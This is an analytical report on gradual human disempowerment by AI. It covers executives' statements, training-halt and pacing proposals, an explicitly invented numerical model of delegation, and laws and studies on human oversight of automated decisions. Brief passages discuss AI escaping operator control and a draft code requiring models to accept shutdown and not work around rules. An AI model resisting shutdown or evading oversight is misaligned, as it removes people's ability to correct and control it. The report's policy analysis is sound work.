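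Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources said some employees believed that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might lead research projects and give orders to people. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources, perhaps according to values derived from human ones. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

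Executives at rival companies took the opposite position. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

On the day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and considered the Axios framing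 uncharitable because people already let AI make some decisions whenever they use it to write software.

Amodei bases his reply on a distinction between governing and doing tasks. He called handing governance to AI a terrible idea, but Constantin (2026) writes in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

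This answers the charge that he favours handover, but it does not address gradual disempowerment. Assessing a loan is a task, and no government hands over authority when one bank automates it. If every bank does so, AI decides which businesses in the country get credit, without anyone having voted on it. The 2025 paper describes this kind of loss. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though nothing has visibly attacked them.

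Competition may also push companies into handover even if their leaders sincerely oppose it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals, because embracing it has been the best predictor of success.

### The pacing proposals

By this time AI companies were also discussing how to slow down. In June, Anthropic had raised the idea of a global pause in connection with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. The analyst Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the idea was mostly strategic marketing and that, without strict verification, countries could ignore a pause. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

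In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, though Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

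These reasons overlap only partly with gradual disempowerment. In his reply to Axios five days earlier, Amodei had said that if AI built its successors with too little supervision, capabilities could advance faster than people could control or adapt to them. Losing control is mainly a concern about misalignment, but having too little time to adapt is closer to gradual disempowerment, because institutions need time to decide which powers people should keep.

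Constantin reports that in the same reply, Amodei said he would accept slowing or stopping some *deployments* to give people time to adapt to job losses. He thus suggested limits on deployment for the replacement of workers, the harm most like gradual disempowerment, and reserved limits on development for AI that builds AI.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, say more explicitly that their reason is to keep humans in control. On the same day as Amodei's proposal, they suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

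Altman had already warned the UN Security Council in September, according to Castro, that people might stop understanding or controlling the decisions of increasingly autonomous AI. Appearing with Brockman at a New York Times conference in November, he called gradually handing society's future over to AI a "terrible idea".

Amodei has accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage without substantially changing what they build. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and benefits if the public associates handover with its rival, so its leaders' statements are weak evidence of their motives. Whatever their motives, the proposal would restrict only AI that is more able than people, but a company can replace a loan officer with a model that is equally good and costs less. Unless the AI companies set the first limit below human ability in most jobs,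 they could keep to the agreement while their customers replaced much of the workforce.

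## Would a halt to training slow the loss of influence?

How much a training halt would slow people's loss of influence depends on what limits delegation to AI. If a bank keeps its loan officers because no existing model can do their work, a halt protects them. But if the bank just hasn't replaced them yet, a halt changes little, at least for a while.

To isolate cause and effect, assume full compliance: every developer obeys the halt, and every organisation obeys whatever limits on delegation apply to it.

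### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two policies would work over time, and are not real-world estimates.

Let *A* be the share of a society's decisions that existing AI could make competitively, and *D* the share that organisations have actually delegated to it. The gap between them, *A* − *D*, is the unused capability. Suppose organisations close this gap at a rate *r*:

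d*D*/d*t* = *r*(*A* − *D*)

The left side is how fast delegation rises, in percentage points a year. Delegation rises quickly when models could do much more than organisations have given them to do, and slows as that gap closes.

At the start, AI could make 40% of decisions (*A*), and organisations have delegated 10%. With *r* at 0.15 a year, the 30-point gap means delegation begins to rise at 0.15 × 30, or 4.5 points a year. Without any policy, *A* rises by 8 points a year and reaches 100% after seven and a half years. A training halt holds *A* at 40%. Delegation limits halve *r* but don't affect *A*.

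| Policy | Delegated after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 14.7% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Training halt | 14.2% | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Delegation limits | 12.5% | 26.0% | 47.8% |
| Both | 12.2% | 19.4% | 25.8% |

In the first year, the halt makes a difference of only about half a point. The gap on the first day is 30 points with or without it, so organisations start delegating at the same speed. The halt removes only the models that would have appeared later in the year. Delegation limits apply to the whole gap immediately and prevent a loss of more than two points.

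Delegation reaches the same level under both policies just before the end of the fifth year. After that, it is lower under the halt, because it can never pass the 40% that existing models can handle. Under the limits, it keeps rising towards 100%, only more slowly.

Which policy is better also depends on where the point of no return lies. Suppose people could no longer recover their influence once AI made half of all decisions. Society would reach that point after 6.9 years with no policy and after 10.6 years with the limits, but never under a permanent halt. If the point were at 30% of decisions, society would reach it after 3.8 years with no policy, 5.9 with the limits and 7.3 with the halt. The halt would still delay the loss longest, but it would not prevent it.

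The example treats every decision as equally important and uses delegation as a measure of lost influence. A real bank might delegate 95% of its loan decisions but keep the few that determine whether a town's largest employer survives.

Several other assumptions matter at least as much. The next table shows the share of decisions delegated after ten years when each one is changed separately.

| Changed assumption | No policy | Training halt | Delegation limits |
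|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Existing AI could make only 15% of decisions | 52.5% | 13.9% | 36.4% |
| Existing AI could make 80% of decisions | 79.0% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| Capability grows twice as fast | 75.3% | 33.3% | 53.1% |
| Better tools add 3 points a year to *A* during the halt | 68.6% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Organisations delegate twice as fast during the halt | 68.6% | 38.5% | 47.8% |
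| Delegation rises by a fixed 4.5 points a year, which limits halve | 55.0% | 40.0% | 32.5% |

### How much existing models could already do

The more capable existing models are, the less a training halt achieves. If they could make 80% of decisions, delegation would stay lower under the limits than under the halt for about 17 years. If they could make only 15%, delegation would barely change under the halt. People who think today's AI is overrated therefore have more reason to expect a halt to work than people who think it can already replace most office workers.

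Nobody has measured *A*. The best-known measure of what models can do is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert would take on each of a large set of tasks, have an AI agent attempt them, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human's time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent would succeed half the time.

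In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's 27-hour figure is weak evidence that existing models could do much of the bank's work, even though a loan officer might spend only a few hours reading a small company's accounts and drafting an assessment. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the figure is for a 50% chance of success, which is too low for a lender that needs nearly every assessment to be right. Someone also has to find the failures, which may take as long as doing the work.

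Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success, projected from general capability scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, and Naam's ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

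These figures are compatible with the completion rates that OpenAI reported, because an agent may finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks and still be reliable only on very short ones. A researcher can discard failed attempts and try again, but a bank cannot undo a bad loan it has already paid out. The amount of unused capability therefore depends on how many failures are acceptable in each kind of work, and a single time horizon cannot measure it.

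Naam's comparison has its own weaknesses, some of which he discusses. The capability score may be a poor basis for projecting time horizons, Anthropic's models may be well ahead of those he could examine, and some tasks that staff assigned may have been impossible. Staff may also give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve. Research at an AI company is probably harder to automate than much of what banks and ministries do.

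If he is right, the ceiling under a halt would be lower than METR's figures suggest. But he also finds that AI is improving at real work much more slowly than the forecasts predict, so a halt would prevent less delegation. In the example, suppose existing AI could make 15% of decisions and capability then rose by only 2 points a year. Delegation would reach 23.5% after ten years with no policy, and a halt would reduce that by about 10 points, compared with 39 if capability rose by the original 8 points a year.

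### How fast capability would otherwise grow

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, but the share of decisions that AI can make doesn't grow as fast. Going from 27 hours to 270 adds only tasks between those lengths, and a bank may have few of them. A model could also improve greatly at mathematics without getting any better at judging a borrower's character. METR's results are therefore compatible with steady growth in *A*, but they don't establish a rate of 8 points a year.

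Progress may be speeding up. METR also studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (as summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted important evidence from the published report. METR cautiously attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI.

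Doubling the growth of *A* in the example raises delegation after five years from 37.7% to 47.8% with no policy, but leaves it at 25.8% under the halt. A halt therefore prevents more delegation when progress is fast, which is the best argument for one even if much existing capability is unused. However, this argument concerns the models of the 2030s, and a halt would do little for a loan officer whom the bank can replace next spring.

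### What sets the pace of delegation

The rate *r* reflects everything that keeps an organisation from using a model that could already do the work, such as old computer systems, nervous managers, regulation, and customers who want to speak to a person. Software development is a good place to look for these obstacles because AI is unusually capable at it and programmers adopted AI early.

Two studies from 2026 give different impressions of how much AI raises software developers' output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, is described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* It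 found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The first study suggests that *r* can jump when management insists. One firm's experience is weak evidence about the average, but competition could lead managers at many firms to insist at about the same time. The second study suggests that using AI for one step of a process may have a much smaller effect on the whole process. If programmers write code nearly three times as fast, but testing, approval and marketing continue at the same pace, the extra code has to wait for those steps.

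Neither study measured delegation or influence. A programmer who produces twice as many changes with AI may still decide what the software should do. Companies could respond to a backlog by letting AI do the testing and approval too, and the human steps that slow a process are often the ones through which people still control it. A low number of releases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the wider view that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, though they expect capabilities to improve quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They also say that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but still meet resistance, which leaves a good deal of capability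 unused.

They criticise some of the AI industry's opponents for relying mainly on slower capability growth to keep society safe. They also criticise people who use limits on adoption to preserve every existing job and institution, though they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

Their view poses a problem for the worked example, whose equation makes delegation speed up at least a little whenever better models raise *A*. If each organisation can manage only so much change in a year, however good the models are, then a new model that can also handle large loans will not speed up a bank that is still struggling to automate small ones.

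The last row of the second table represents this case. Delegation rises by a fixed 4.5 points a year as long as unused capability remains, so a training halt has no effect for more than six and a half years, until delegation reaches 40% and stops there. Limits that halved the pace would keep delegation below that level for over 13 years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about what holds AI back, a halt would do almost nothing to slow the loss of influence in its first years, and people might abandon it before it began to work.

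The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. A better model can reduce the organisational obstacles, such as by making fewer errors for staff to check or by working with old software that would otherwise have to be replaced first. And if competition forces organisations to use AI, as Krueger argues, a larger advantage from using it would presumably push them harder. But the example assumes that the speed of delegation depends directly on capability, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that capability is growing.

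### Competition during a halt

A halt would leave AI companies with the same customers and rivals but no better model to sell. They would have to compete on price, reliability and how well their products fit into customers' work.

Tools built around a fixed model could bring a good deal of progress. The bank might give its model access to more records, a program that checks its arithmetic, and a second copy to look for mistakes in the first one's drafts. Engineers might also connect the model to the payment system so that an approval releases the money automatically. None of this requires a more capable model, but each improvement could let the bank hand the model a decision that its staff previously had to make.

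In the example, modest improvements in tools undo the halt's advantage. If better tools raise the ceiling *A* by 3 points a year, well under half of its original growth, it moves from 40% to 70% over the decade, even though nobody trains a more capable model. Delegation then reaches 47.8% after ten years, the same as with the delegation limits.

There is little direct evidence on how much tools can improve a model's performance without further training. Researchers could find out by giving a model from early 2025 the best tools of late 2026 and testing it on ordinary office work. A large improvement would mean that a training halt limits AI capabilities much less than it appears to. A small improvement would suggest that most of the recent gains came from the models.

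A halt might also make organisations delegate faster. A bank that expects a much better model next year has a reason to wait before it reorganises its lending department. Once the halt begins, it can build on the present model without worrying that its investment will soon be out of date. AI companies could move engineers from research to customer support and use their training chips to run more copies of existing models. If *r* rose from 0.15 to 0.20 as a result, delegation would be slightly higher with the halt than without it for about the first two years. If *r* doubled, delegation would be higher for nearly four years.

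Expectations can also make a halt more effective. Kulveit and colleagues describe people investing less in human skills because they expect AI to replace them, and a halt can reverse this. A bank that knew models would stay as they are would have good reason to train officers for the large loans that AI handled badly, and students would have a reason to choose the career. But they would have to believe that the halt would last, since a six-month pause gives a student no reason to begin a four-year degree.

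A halt might also slow deployment by making AI more expensive to use. Investors who fund an AI company today may be paying mostly for what its future models could earn. Without that prospect, the company might have to charge customers the full cost of running its current models, and some uses would stop being worthwhile. But it would also stop paying for enormous training runs, so prices could just as well fall. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

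### Which decisions lie above the ceiling

People's influence depends more on which decisions they keep than on how many. A halt to training can indefinitely prevent the mechanisms of disempowerment that require AI not yet built, but it does nothing about those that require only wider use of existing AI.

Judgment is the clearest example of office work that models still do poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has greatly improved models at coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where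 success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research.

Many of the decisions that keep societal systems serving people look more like open-ended tasks than tasks with checkable answers. A court may need to decide what counts as reasonable, and a minister whether a policy is fair. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

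But the gap is narrowing in at least one area. METR describes newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Each year without a halt could therefore allow AI to do more of the work that requires judgment. If the halt in the example began after three years instead of immediately, it would fix the ceiling at 64%, and delegation after ten years would be 50.5% instead of 33.3%.

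Poor performance doesn't necessarily stop an organisation from delegating work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI-made songs, stories and pictures spread because they are cheap and easy to personalise, even though AI cannot always match the best human work. A ministry short of money might similarly accept mediocre AI judgments on appeals against its decisions. Delegation depends on whether AI is worth using, which may be the case well before it is as good as a skilled person. AI has probably reached that point already in much of culture.

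The argument for a ceiling is stronger if influence depends on the last few things that only people can do. Kulveit and colleagues include an illustrative chart, inspired by work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. Wages rise at first because AI makes everything around people's remaining tasks cheaper, and each of those tasks still needs a person. Wages collapse later, but before AI can do everything.

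Suppose the bank automates everything except its largest loans. It would then depend heavily on the officers who decide those loans, and these officers could demand high pay or refuse to carry out a policy they opposed. A halt that kept AI from ever doing this last part of the work would protect a great deal of human influence, even if *D* were high. Similarly, a government that still needed human soldiers would depend heavily on them, even if it had replaced all its clerks.

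Absolute disempowerment probably requires an economy and a state that can run almost entirely without people. Existing models are far from able to run either, partly because so much of the work is physical. This is the best reason to think that a training halt could prevent the worst outcomes rather than only delay them.

However, the chart is an illustration, not a forecast, and wages are only one kind of influence. The bank would also still need only a few people. If ten officers kept their bargaining power and a thousand lost theirs, the bank would still depend on humans, but most people would have no more say than under full automation. A halt could therefore stop disempowerment partway, at a stage that closely resembles power concentration.

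### Short delays

A short pause has a much smaller effect than a permanent cap. In the example, a complete one-year freeze in capability, followed by growth at the original rate, would reduce delegation after ten years from 68.6% to 64.5%. This would delay the process by about a year or less, and organisations would continue putting existing capability to use during the pause.

In practice, pausing training may not stop AI capabilities from advancing. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the main training run) of its next model by six weeks but continued its other research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its own mathematical model to estimate that this delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group suspects the estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,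 Part 2”*).

This estimate concerns dangerous capabilities and doesn't directly measure influence. Still, a three-day delay to all of *A* in the worked example would reduce delegation after five years by about 0.03 percentage points. Six weeks without pretraining causes so little delay because researchers can keep improving methods in the meantime and apply what they learn once training begins. If a training halt left research untouched, progress could build up in the same way and take effect when the halt ended.

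Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next one might do more. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months, if developers applied it to every improvement starting in January 2027. That milestone is closer to what matters for disempowerment, because reaching it would mean a very high *A* for office work. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by about four weeks if the wait lasted throughout the period of rapid progress.

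*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Since both estimates come from one forecasting model, their agreement adds little confidence. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

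In the worked example, freezing *A* for five months and then letting it rise as before reduces delegation after five years from 37.7% to 36.0%. A government might still value five months if it had a law on delegation ready to pass. Without such a law, people would mostly lose the same influence slightly later. Lifland considers such delays helpful but far too short. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years. His reason is that he doubts anyone will soon know how to align superintelligence, a concern that has little to do with how quickly banks replace their staff.

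### What a comprehensive halt would change

A comprehensive halt could lower the ceiling instead of just fixing it. If governments withdrew enough models at the start of the worked example to cut *A* from 40% to 20%, delegation would reach 11.4% after one year, 15.3% after five and 17.8% after ten. This is better than any policy in the first table, including the halt and the limits combined, and it works from the first year because it removes unused capability immediately.

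How far the ceiling falls depends on which models the halt covers. A halt that exempted the bank's lending model would protect the loan officers little better than a training halt would.

Models with published weights are a further complication because nobody can recall them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took each model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

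Raschka's date slightly affects the result, because the lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Other measures give broadly similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capability index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the lengths of tasks that open and closed models could complete.

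The gap may be wider on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembled the public tests. A bank's files are private, so the longer lag could be more relevant to its work.

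Even that is short compared with the time an organisation takes to change how it works. If *A* rises by 8 points a year, as in the example, a lag of 93 days amounts to about 2 points and a lag of ten months to nearly 7. A halt that made developers withdraw every closed model, but let people keep running open models they had already downloaded, would therefore lower the ceiling from 40% to between 33% and 38%, leaving most of the unused capability in place.

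An ordinary training halt would probably let open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, because it forbids only models more capable than those that already exist. After some months, anyone with enough hardware might be able to download and run a model as capable as the halt allows. Competition from these models would push prices down, and no later decision by an AI company could take the capability away.

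To lower the ceiling substantially, a comprehensive halt would also have to restrict running downloaded models, or reduce the supply of chips so that fewer copies could run. Assuming full compliance leaves open whether governments could enforce such restrictions. Ending chip production would act slowly and leave the bank's model just as capable, but if computing power became scarce and expensive, a loan officer might once again cost less than the model.

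Timing matters more for a comprehensive halt than for a training halt. If governments in the example waited five years before cutting *A* to 20%, organisations would already have delegated 37.7% of decisions and would have to take back almost half of them. A rule against running the models would force them to do so at once, even if they no longer had anyone who knew the work. A halt that would have preserved the bank's lending department in the first year might leave the bank unable to lend in the fifth.

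## Could limits on delegation and deployment do the job instead?

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits such as human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems' ownership of assets. Unlike a training halt, these limits would apply to existing models as well as future ones. They also propose that governments restrict AI's autonomy in some fields and its participation in markets. Part of a tax on AI revenue would subsidise human work in key sectors, and cultural norms would discourage AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough.

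"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that limits on delegation and deployment "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". Every limit gives up something valuable, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by evading it. Limits also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, because the strongest economies might otherwise be the ones where people have the least influence. The paper still says limits could be important steps towards something more robust.

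Both of these reasons concern competition. But even if everyone obeyed limits on delegation and deployment, the limits might protect only the appearance of human influence, or protect real influence in too few places.

### Rules that already exist

Governments and at least one company have already adopted or proposed rules of this kind, mostly to protect individuals from unfair or unsafe treatment. The last column of the table gives this report's own analysis.

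| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires or forbids | Which loss of influence it could slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to monitor, override and stop high-risk AI systems | Loss of human discretion in public offices, courts, hiring and personal lending |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | In force since 2018, with changes under negotiation | Restricts significant decisions about a person that a machine makes alone | Complete delegation of decisions about individuals |
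| Idaho and Utah personhood laws | Passed in 2022 and 2024 | AI may not have legal personhood | AI owning assets in its own name |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company director | AI holding assets and formally running companies |
| New York City's law on hiring tools | Enforced since 2023 | Employers must have the tools audited for bias and notify applicants | Very little, since a tool may still make the decision |
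| French rule on court decisions | In force | Judges may not base a decision about someone's behaviour on automated personality profiling | Loss of human discretion in courts |
| US military directive on autonomous weapons | Policy, reissued in 2023 | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Loss of the state's dependence on soldiers |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal to other governments | Would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks | Depends on the text |
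| Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Voluntary draft, not yet used in training | Models must accept shutdown and may not work around rules to finish a task | AI escaping its operator's control |

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of these rules on oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, rank job applicants, decide on public benefits or assist judges. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build these systems so that an overseer can understand their limitations, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

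Article 14 requires only that people *can* oversee a system effectively. Another part of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither provision sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But governments can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistaken match could lead to someone losing their freedom.

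None of this applies yet. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the Act, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on developers' quality management, and were still working on the rest.

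The delay has not satisfied the Act's critics in industry and academia. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. Limits on AI can therefore come under pressure before they have constrained anyone.

Europe's older rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission summarises it in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. People have a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes without human intervention and that have legal or other significant effects on them. Such decisions are still allowed if the person expressly consents, a contract makes automation necessary, or the law authorises it. The organisation must then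 protect the person's rights in other ways, which may include letting them ask for human intervention.

A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign whatever the model decides. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. But the GDPR protects only people, so a shopkeeper who trades in their own name could use Article 22 against the bank, while a small company applying for the same loan could not.

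In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from Austrian labour representatives in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard".

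Member states were reluctant. Their first compromise draft dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated the existing right, with exceptions. Member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that talks could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position.

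The United Kingdom loosened its version in a 2025 law. The new wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". How much the rule covers now depends largely on what courts and regulators accept as meaningful.

The American personhood laws address a different route to disempowerment, in which AI systems accumulate their own wealth. Most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require AI systems to own anything. The laws would stop an AI system from owning a bank, for example, but they would not affect a bank whose human shareholders let a model choose every loan and investment.

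Rules on AI in hiring have a similar gap. They protect applicants but not the jobs themselves, so an employer could comply fully and still stop hiring beginners. New York City's law does not even require a person to make the final choice. California came closer in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it.

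The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment, a flexible standard that does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could satisfy it by judging in advance where and when to use the weapon. Kulveit and colleagues care about a different restraint, which is that soldiers can refuse to fire on their own population. One commander who approves an entire operation is much easier to replace than a thousand soldiers.

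The Manchester Compact is the broadest and vaguest proposal. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to pursue the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. If "control" means the ability to switch a system off, most organisations could sign without changing what they delegate. The compact would do more against gradual disempowerment if it listed decisions that a person must make.

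Microsoft's draft code, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at its task. The code governs how the model behaves towards its operator, so it would not stop a bank from instructing an obedient Microsoft model to decide every loan application. Microsoft can also revise the code at any time.

### Whether overseers really decide

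A human overseer preserves human influence only if they can notice bad decisions and change them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour, because there may be too much of it, happening too fast, to follow. Overseers may also need one AI system's help to review another's decisions.

Poland tried something similar with much simpler software. From 2014, a scoring system sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Staff at job centres could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Staff lacked time, feared having to justify changes to their managers, and thought the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against part of it.

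A low rate of changes could also mean that the computer was usually right. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by planting errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

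Warning people about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received correct advice throughout scored 85% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%. The trial was small and the cases were on paper, but these doctors had more training than most officials are likely to get.

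Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including civil servants in the last one. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud.

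Overseers can also catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-protection tool to show staff wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, including what the caller had just told them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates the problem when it objects that Article 14 relies on oversight with no evidence that it works. But the Allegheny staff had that other information and the freedom to use it, and a rule can require oversight without providing either.

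Human oversight can preserve influence over decisions and still make them worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A government that wants accurate decisions therefore has a reason to take away the power to override.

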